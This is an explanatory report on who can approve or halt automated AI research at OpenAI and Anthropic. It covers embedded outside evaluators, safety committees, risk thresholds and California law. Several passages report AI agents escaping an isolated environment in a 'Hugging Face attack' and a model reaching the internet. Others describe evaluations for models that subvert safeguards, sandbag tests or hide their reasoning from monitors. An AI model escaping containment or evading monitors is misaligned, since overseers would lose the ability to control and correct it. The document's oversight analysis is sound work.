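### Rivals who don't stop

A company that refuses a project can't stop its competitors from going ahead. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". NPR reported that in November 2026 Altman called the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was a bad thing.

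Even an approver who cares only about the public can be misled by a race. Suppose a rival is planning the project from the invented example, with the same 1 percent risk, and the approver believes that her own company is more careful and would run it at 0.8 percent. If her approval made the rival drop out, the expected harm would fall from $100 billion to $80 billion. If the rival carried on and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would rise to about 1.8 percent, and the expected harm to about $180 billion, counting the $10 trillion only once if both projects ended in disaster. Joining the race to make it safer reduces the expected harm only if it displaces a less careful developer, and the approver usually can't know whether it will.

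Common rules would help with this without necessarily requiring an outside approver. For example, each company's own committee could apply a shared rule that agents can't work unattended for more than a day, as long as companies could trust that their rivals were complying. Coxon himself wanted more coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would leave nothing to approve.

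Outside approval is more useful when a rule calls for judgment. If the rule requires "adequate safeguards", each company has a reason to read those words loosely and to suspect that its rivals are doing the same. An outside body could apply one standard to all of them. It would need authority over every serious competitor, because stopping one company would leave the others free to continue.

### Whether outsiders would decide better

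Outside approvers can end up serving the industry they are supposed to control, a problem known as regulatory capture. The Los Angeles Times described the regulation that big AI firms have proposed as "tantamount to self-regulation". Furlong reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had joined forces to found a political action committee, and that Meta was funding candidates friendly to the industry. Governments may also want speed for their own reasons. The Associated Press noted that the Trump administration has been keen to win the race with China. An official with that goal might approve the hypothetical project without any lobbying.

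Capture would weaken an outside approver, but the company would first have to win that approver over, whereas its own directors start with a $35 billion incentive to approve. A captured regulator could still be worse than none if its approval made a dangerous project look safe or protected the company from lawsuits.

An outsider can also be too cautious. The public would blame an official for a disaster but might never notice a cure that came two years late, so the official may refuse projects whose risks society should accept. Reviews also take time, and outside approval would add another one. Fried said that even needing agreement from Anthropic's Trust "can throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

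The remaining objection is that outsiders know too little, but Toner's experience suggests that a board can have the same problem. She said that Altman had withheld information from OpenAI's directors for years and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor and Summers replied that an independent review had found that Altman did not act improperly. If Toner is right, an outsider might learn more than a director who relies on management, provided the law entitled the outsider to documents and penalized anyone who misled her. She would still need access to the models, and staff who could test them, to avoid approving research on the company's word.

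## The case for company approval under outside checks

Supporters of the middle view would leave approval with company bodies, under binding standards, but let outsiders inspect the evidence and tell the public when they disagree. They hope to keep an internal approver's knowledge and speed while making its carelessness or bias harder to hide.

Several of the best-known supporters of company approval under outside checks run or oversee the AI developers themselves. They know the research well, but they would also keep the final say, so the powers they would give outsiders matter more than their general support for oversight.

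### What the supporters propose

When Christiano joined OpenAI's SSC in September 2026, he wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and stressed that both numbers were subjective. He thought companies could do a lot on their own by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about how well their safeguards work, but that reaching an acceptable level of risk would take coordination within and between countries. He didn't say who should act against a company whose results look bad.

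In September, Jakub Pachocki suggested that voluntary safety policies might have to become mandatory. On 22 November he was more specific, calling on developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on that essay in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safeguards and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, roughly whether people can reliably tell what a model is doing.

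OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is exp(−mean of ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of a test text before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores mean better predictions. Companies could compare scores only if they used the same test text and divided it into pieces in the same way.

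A shared score could work reasonably well as a trigger for reviewing a training run. It would be less useful for deciding how much freedom to give research agents, because a model's perplexity doesn't depend on how long the company runs it or how much computing power it gets. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and those would have to cover autonomy and computing budgets.

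Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also conceded that interpreting the standards would take some judgment. Whoever exercises that judgment is in effect the approver, so if each company's own committee does it, the proposal amounts to internal approval with shared terminology.

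OpenAI was more specific in 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* predicted that the most capable projects would eventually need an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI reportedly did not intend its September 2026 standards proposal as licensing or model approval. That month it also promised to build voluntary standards with other laboratories, "with or without government support", and to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

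Dario Amodei's main contribution to the middle view concerns access for outside evaluators. In September he wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But bank inspectors work for an agency that can order the bank to stop doing something, while embedded evaluators work for an organization that the AI company invited in.

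### Evaluators inside Anthropic

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) sets out a standard for such arrangements. It recommends that evaluators examine at least how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. An approver of automated research would need information on all three subjects.

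Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and it already ran a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture would plainly fail that test, whatever the quality of Faculty's work.

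METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, got much better terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can assess incidents and safety practices as well as models, and can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees.

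This access addresses a problem METR faced when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report from outside. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including a survey of how staff used the models and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Inside the company, METR can in principle check how Anthropic produced such evidence.

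METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Organizations in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves approval rights over new evaluators' reports while the two sides build a working relationship. Anthropic therefore decides which evaluators move up to a tier where they can publish criticism without its approval.

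### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and the terms vary by assessor.

Apollo Research has the most detailed public brief, set out in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors. The team will assess whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions depend on each other, since finding no attempts at subversion in the logs is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught one.

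Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish information from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal.

METR will study misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run and can examine saved versions of the model, transcripts of the model's behavior and monitoring records. The study is close to what someone approving the next large run would want to know. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed, and a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors still depends on an agreement about scope.

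Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviors such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction is a problem for a check on automated research, because the most important models may never be released to the public. A follow-up planned for early 2027 would examine how test results influence release decisions.

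The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models as they compute. It will help OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its findings, monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. He also pointed out that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

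Critics said that this fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI can also veto members of the assessors' teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

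Some employees may now hesitate to tell outside evaluators about worrying results, even when they have permission. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a republished CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this, but whoever is right, other employees will probably remember the dismissals.

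Even with better access, outsiders have a large volume of material to review. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, two of them from METR, had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Six people at Anthropic have more time but far more to examine.

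### Safety cases, the White House accord and state law

OpenAI's September proposal for safety cases would add a check before a frontier training run continues. An outsider could challenge a specific step in the developer's argument, such as the claim that monitors would notice sabotage, instead of searching the whole company for problems. Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety-case documents, and OpenAI describes the new assessments as complementing its safety cases. But people who want the run to continue may include only the arguments for continuing, so the document works as a check if someone with other motives reads it before the run goes ahead.

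On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, in which President Trump encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord did not specify how much access these outsiders would have, who would fund them or to whom they would report. OpenAI described its four assessors as supporting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz worried that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

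California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further in one respect, because companies have to comply with it. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of those risks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. But the state gets the company's own summary of the risk and has no right to test the model. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

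Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with the outside checkers. In SB 813, as introduced, state senator Jerry McNerney proposed that the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI systems, and that certification help a developer defend itself in court if the system later caused harm. Certification would be voluntary. AB 1405, from assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register would make it easier to find a qualified auditor and harder for a bad one to stay in business, but it wouldn't by itself require any company to let an auditor examine its research.

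The table compares how these checks apply to automated research. AB 1405 has no row because it regulates auditors and adds no check on developers.

| Check | Internal research or release? | Can the outsider see the evidence? | Can the outsider publish a dissent? | Can the outsider stop the work? | Who selects and pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Both | Yes, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams can | Yes, with narrow redactions | No | Anthropic selects; it has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funds |
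| Faculty at Anthropic | Both, as announced | Terms still unsettled when Anthropic named it | Terms still unsettled when Anthropic named it | No | Anthropic selects and pays |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Mostly training and internal use | Selected models, data and staff | Partly; Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, Transluce nothing on internal-only models | No | OpenAI selects |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Training runs | Transluce sees some documents | Only under an assessor's own terms | No | OpenAI writes its own cases |
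| White House accord | Safety controls in general | Left to each company | Left to each company | No | Companies choose their auditors |
| SB 53 | Both | Company summaries and incident reports | The state can publish anonymized incident summaries | No, but the attorney general can seek penalties | State officials, with public money |
| SB 813, as introduced | Certified models and applications | Yes, as needed for certification | It could withdraw certification | No | Attorney general designates certifiers; developers choose to apply |

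### Whether being watched changes the decision

None of these outsiders can stop a training run or cut an agent's computing budget. The middle view therefore depends on whether approvers will decide differently when they have to let outsiders examine their decisions.

In the previous section's hypothetical project, directors who cared about the public still approved if they put the chance of disaster at 0.3 percent when it was really 1 percent. An outside evaluator wouldn't need a veto to change that decision, because directors who were shown evidence for the true figure would see that the expected harm was twice what the project would earn, and they would change their minds.

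The same evidence would not change the decision of directors who count only the company's losses. Their expected loss would rise from $4.5 billion to $15 billion, still well below the $50 billion they hope to earn. Access to the evidence can correct an honest mistake, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

Publishing the disagreement could change those directors' calculation if the reaction cost the company more than the $35 billion net gain they expect, which is about 2.3 percent of its $1.5 trillion value. If they thought there was only an even chance of any reaction, it would have to cost more than $70 billion. Shareholders who care only about returns have no reason to sell just because strangers are at risk. The share price would fall mainly if shareholders expected customers to leave, staff to resign or governments to intervene.

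Some evidence suggests that publicity influences these companies. Altman promised employee-like access after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators as of 5 October. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions. On 15 October it gave METR the right to publish without approval, though it isn't clear what changed its position, if anything did. Granting access is a much smaller concession than abandoning a research program. OpenAI's pilots began too recently to show how it would respond to an unwelcome finding.

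Governments and courts can make it riskier for a company to ignore a published dissent. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A prosecutor in such a case could cite an evaluator's report that the company had ignored a warning. Directors who expect that may want a much better reason before they overrule the evaluator.

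Outside checks can also make an approver less careful. A committee might treat a clean report on one training run as permission for a larger run that nobody outside the company has examined. Staff who know that evaluators will read their messages may stop writing their doubts down. Evaluators who want the company to invite them back have a reason to soften their conclusions, even if their contract lets them publish anything.

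Timing may be a bigger weakness than any of these. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit. But if agents produce a new training method in October, the company uses it in November and the evaluators report in March, the findings come too late to influence the decision to use it.

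A company could fix this and keep the final decision. It could require a written opinion from its embedded evaluators before any large training run or any big increase in its agents' computing budget, and send that opinion directly to the SSC or to Anthropic's board and Trust. The committee could still approve the work over an objection, but it would have to publish its reasons. Each review would take time, perhaps a few weeks for a large run, but the company could reserve reviews for the few decisions that matter most. A law would have to back the requirement, or the company could drop it once an opinion became inconvenient.

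The directors might approve the run even if the evaluators object. METR could publish its objection without Anthropic's permission, but the run would continue unless a court or government had the power to stop it.

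## What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can and cannot stop

Unless a court or government intervened, an order to stop a training run at OpenAI would have to come from management, a board or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee is best known for its power to delay releases. Since October 2025 it should also have a contractual right to approve some of the company's other actions. That right could make it an approver of automated research, depending largely on the terms of a contract that OpenAI hasn't published.

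### From giving advice to approving actions

In May 2024 the committee could only make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to advise the board on the safety of his own projects.

The review ended in September with a stronger committee, which no longer included Altman and could, together with the full board, delay releases. OpenAI also announced that the committee would approve a new safety framework with criteria for launching models. This could matter more than a veto over any one release, because whoever sets the criteria influences every later decision. But under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group advises on proposed changes to it and management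 decides, with no separate vote by the committee. It's unclear whether this is the framework OpenAI had said the committee would approve.

The committee's current powers come from OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, when the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the SSC would remain a committee of the nonprofit and oversee safety and security at the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates", which include the for-profit company. The two organizations would also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions relating to safety and security.

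### Releases, and perhaps research

The committee has clear power over releases. It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power in almost the same words. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called this power one of two "silver linings".

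It is less clear whether the committee can stop training and internal use. On a broad reading of the California memorandum, it can, because its oversight covers model development as well as deployment, and leaving research agents unsupervised for a month looks like an action relating to safety. The committee could also require a human reviewer or a cap on computing power to reduce the risk.

On a narrow reading, the committee can do no more than halt a release, since that is the most severe measure in the text. The approval right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and before October 2025 OpenAI had publicly described only a power to stop releases. The right refers back to the committee's oversight of "processes and practices", which could mean the general rules for running agents rather than any particular experiment.

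The broad reading fits the wording somewhat better, because a committee that could only block releases would have little need for a say over model development. But the reference to earlier practice could narrow the right considerably, and only people who know how the committee worked before the restructuring can tell by how much.

The contract and the nonprofit board's written resolution of September 2024, which set out the committee's authority, would probably settle the matter. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose the relevant text of both and to explain what it counts as a safety or security issue. California's attorney general should have a copy of the contract, because OpenAI had to provide one.

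Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit, hinted at how OpenAI sees their roles when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. He called the for-profit the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety research staff, so he may not have been thinking of the committee. Still, "grantmaking organization" would be an odd way to describe a body that regularly approves or refuses the company's research.

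### What directors must put first, and who can enforce it

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, says the rule that directors consider only the mission in the for-profit's safety decisions is part of a structure that requires "primacy for safety and security". But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the rule doesn't specify how much risk a benefit can justify. A director could therefore follow the rule and still approve a risky experiment because she expects it to lead to an earlier cure for cancer.

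The rule also covers only the for-profit's board and the members of the SSC, so it does not cover a research executive who decides to let agents run for a month. If nobody brings that decision to the board or the SSC, the rule may never apply to it.

If the for-profit ignored the committee, the nonprofit would be the first to enforce the terms, either by holding the for-profit to the contract or by removing its directors. California's attorney general has an agreement with the nonprofit and can take disputes about that agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI can't end the agreement without his written consent, but the agreement sets no penalties, so he would have to persuade the court to order a remedy. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The California agreement gives members of the public no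 right to enforce it.

Neither attorney general has to approve a training run. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the for-profit, weaker rights for its own special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. It doesn't need the attorney general's consent under these notice requirements, but the notice would give the attorney general time to go to court, for instance if OpenAI tried to take away the committee's power to halt releases, which it promised to preserve.

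### The chain of decision

The Preparedness Framework sets out who decides what before a matter reaches the committee. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), but the April 2025 version still appears to be in force. Not For Private Gain complained in September that this version was out of date because it predates the restructuring and mentions only one board. OpenAI was still using the framework's High and Critical levels on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

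Staff first run automated tests on a model. Each test has a score, set in advance, that suggests the model may have reached one of the levels. The staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a "Capabilities Report". Accounts differ on who does this work now. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

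The advisory group then concludes that the model has reached the level, that it hasn't, or that it needs a closer look, for example by outside experts. If the model has reached the level, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions. It also makes the final decision when it's unclear whether the framework covers a system.

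The group's recommendations go to the chief executive or someone he designates, who accepts whatever risk remains and makes the final decision, even if the group unanimously objects. OpenAI specified that the group can't "filibuster", meaning that management can decide without it.

The SSC comes last. Under the framework it has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports. The framework sets no deadline for telling the committee about a decision, and it is the board that can reverse one. The newer agreements with the attorneys general let the committee itself require changes, so it presumably no longer has to go through the board.

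In November OpenAI described safety reviews that take place when a model moves from research to internal deployment, and again when it moves to external deployment. It added that the conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" apparently lets management choose which conclusions to send them. These reviews also do little about agents that get more time or computing power without moving to a new stage.

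### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's two levels for AI self-improvement have very different consequences. At High, where a model helps as much as giving every researcher a good engineering assistant, OpenAI requires only security controls, such as strict limits on who can access the model, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and security staff on call around the clock. These controls make the model harder to steal or tamper with, but they don't limit how long it may do research unattended.

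The rule for cybersecurity is stricter. Before OpenAI deploys a model rated High in that category widely inside the company, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning against the model itself causing harm. It's strange that the self-improvement category has no such rule of its own, since a model that speeds up AI research will do much of that work inside the company. The cybersecurity rule still covers both GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, and Astra, which is at Critical. OpenAI also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model at High or Critical in any category can work autonomously for long periods.

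OpenAI describes an early and a late sign of Critical, its level for fully automated research. Its example of the late sign is an advance like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, made in just four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have gone through about three generations of models before it confirmed the sign. The early sign, an agent better than human research scientists, could come in time to be useful, but there is no agreed test for it. The forum essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling such an agent from current models, which already beat people at some narrow tasks.

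OpenAI's framework halts development at Critical until there are safeguards that meet "a Critical standard", which OpenAI hasn't defined there because it planned to do so before any model reached that level. Another passage requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, so writing them down isn't enough. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

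The rule to halt may not be legally binding either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the document that counts under California's SB 53, and Not For Private Gain found no promise there to stop development at Critical. OpenAI could argue that this framework and the Preparedness Framework complement each other, and it calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. But that description also suggests that breaking the halt rule might damage the company's reputation without leading to a fine.

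OpenAI does not appear to have declared that it has reached either level of self-improvement. Its announcements about the Critical level concern cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described Astra as the first model the company had rated Critical in that category, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the rating when the model came out two days later. Lehane's September denial that fully autonomous self-improvement is happening comes close to ruling out the Critical level for self-improvement, though it was a blog post and not a formal finding.

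High is harder to rule out. OpenAI's "automated research intern" sounds much like a capable engineering assistant. But High depends on how much the model helps researchers compared with 2024, and OpenAI's count of agent-workdays measures how long agents work, regardless of the quality of that work. The company may have good reasons for not declaring High, but outsiders have little evidence to check them against. According to the forum essay, outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), but not for self-improvement.

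### A month without human review

Suppose a research team at OpenAI wants 100 agents to run small training experiments for 30 days. The agents will choose each experiment based on earlier results, and nobody will read their plans or findings until the end. They use an Astra-class model that OpenAI already uses internally and hasn't declared High or Critical for self-improvement. Automated monitoring stays on.

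| Body | When it would learn of the request | Is its consent required? | What the published documents leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research managers | At the start | Presumably, since they control staff and computing | Who can allow a month of unattended work |
| Safety and security staff | When the team sets up isolation and monitoring | Unclear, though the work must meet their security rules | Whether they can refuse a plan that meets the rules |
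| Safety Advisory Group | If someone refers the request to it | No, it only recommends | Who has to refer it |
| Chief executive or delegate | With the group's recommendation, or earlier | Yes, if the framework covers the request | Who the delegate is |
| SSC | When management reports it or the committee asks | Yes on the broad reading of its approval right, no on the narrow one | What counts as an action relating to safety |
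| The two boards | If management or the SSC raises it | No, but a board can reverse the decision | Which board, since the framework predates the split |
| Attorneys general | Perhaps at a regular meeting | No | Whether such meetings cover research plans |

The request could easily stop at the first row. The framework covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, but this model is already in use. The framework also covers a significant change in how OpenAI uses an existing model, if the old safeguards report no longer reasonably applies. Removing the employees clearly makes that report out of date if it relied on them to approve the agents' risky actions. But if it relied on isolation and automated monitors, the team can argue that nothing important has changed. The advisory group would decide only if someone asked it to, and a team that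 wants to start on Monday has little reason to ask.

Suppose a safety researcher asks the advisory group whether the framework applies. The group finds that it does and recommends that people review the results every week. The chief executive thinks this would slow the work too much and approves the original plan, which he is entitled to do.

The SSC would now have to consent before the agents could start if its approval right is read broadly, but not if it is read narrowly. In the narrow case, the committee might still be able to insist on weekly reviews to reduce the risk, but only if it heard about the plan in time. It can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask about, and its chair's access to the for-profit board's meetings and information doesn't help if management hasn't told the board either.

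If the committee wanted its own check, the nonprofit could ask the for-profit for engineers to inspect the experiments. The California agreement entitles the nonprofit to the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board has the final say if the two disagree. The attorney general would probably hear about a project even later. Senior staff of the for-profit have to be available to meet his office every quarter, so a 30-day project could start and finish between meetings.

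During the month, the staff who answer alerts would be the people most able to stop the agents. By October OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations, as well as employees' use of its coding agent, Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In a replay of the records of the Hugging Face attack, the new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In a real incident in September, the system detected within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

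That is a good record for catching break-ins, although the replay tested the system on an attack OpenAI already knew about. Research can also produce worrying results without a break-in. For example, the agents might discover a training method that raises a model's scores but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. The monitors might not flag this, because no data was stolen and no server was attacked, and the agents could build on the method for weeks.

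One of the experiments might also produce a much more capable model than anyone expected. If OpenAI foresees a severe risk during development, it is supposed to choose a version of the model for testing before the work is finished. In this project nobody would look at the results until day 30, so until then nobody would know that a version was worth testing.

If a model were rated Critical for self-improvement, the halt on development would apply and the experiments shouldn't go ahead, even if the SSC never heard of the request. But the advisory group judges whether a model has reached Critical, and the chief executive, who has just approved the experiments, makes the final decision on the group's recommendations.

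## What Anthropic's officer, board and trust can and cannot stop

Anthropic's chief executive also makes the final decision on most safety matters, but jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about a decision after management has made it.

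### The officer and the chief executive

The RSO's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of the company's risk assessments. That power is broader than the one OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) clearly has over releases. But the SSC is a board committee, while the RSO is a member of Anthropic's staff.

The officer also settles questions about what the policy means, and the policy doesn't list the development decisions that count as "relevant". So if a research team wants to give its agents more freedom, the officer can decide whether the plan needs the officer's own approval.

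The chief executive's formal role is in approving the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers what the models can do, what could go wrong, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development and deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. The policy calls for both of them to approve, so either one can presumably refuse, but it has no procedure for settling a disagreement between them.

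### What the board and the Trust approve

After the two executives approve a Risk Report, they promptly send it to the board and the Trust, along with their decisions and the internal criticism. Ordinarily, neither body has to consent.

The exception is a decision to go ahead that relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. Suppose Anthropic believed that research agents across the industry created a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and that withdrawing its own agents would lower this to 1.9 percent. It could argue for continuing because its agents add only 0.1 percentage points. The board and the Trust would then both have to approve the Risk Report explicitly. This approval requirement is the closest thing to a veto over research that the policy gives the Trust.

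Management has some influence over whether the exception applies. If a report concludes that the risk is low in absolute terms, the executives can approve it alone. Anthropic reached that conclusion about automated research with the models it had on 15 July 2026, and the evaluator METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The RSO's power to interpret the policy presumably includes deciding whether marginal risk played "a major role" in a decision.

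The board has more control over the policy itself. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which can object but can't block them. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so if a rule hindered a research project, the executives and the board could remove it without warning anyone outside the company.

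Apart from its role under the policy, the board keeps its ordinary power over the chief executive, so a majority of directors could forbid a training run at any time. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The policy doesn't mention this committee and assigns the board's duties to the board as a whole. The board could delegate more power to the committee, but the policy doesn't require the committee's consent for research.

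### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy has one threshold for automated AI research. The company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The company also meets it if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably caused by automation.

The acceleration must double the normal rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

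Anthropic has to make this comparison with two baselines: the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions, and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. If the expected gain were ninefold a year but an earlier stretch had reached twelvefold, progress would have to reach 144-fold a year to count.

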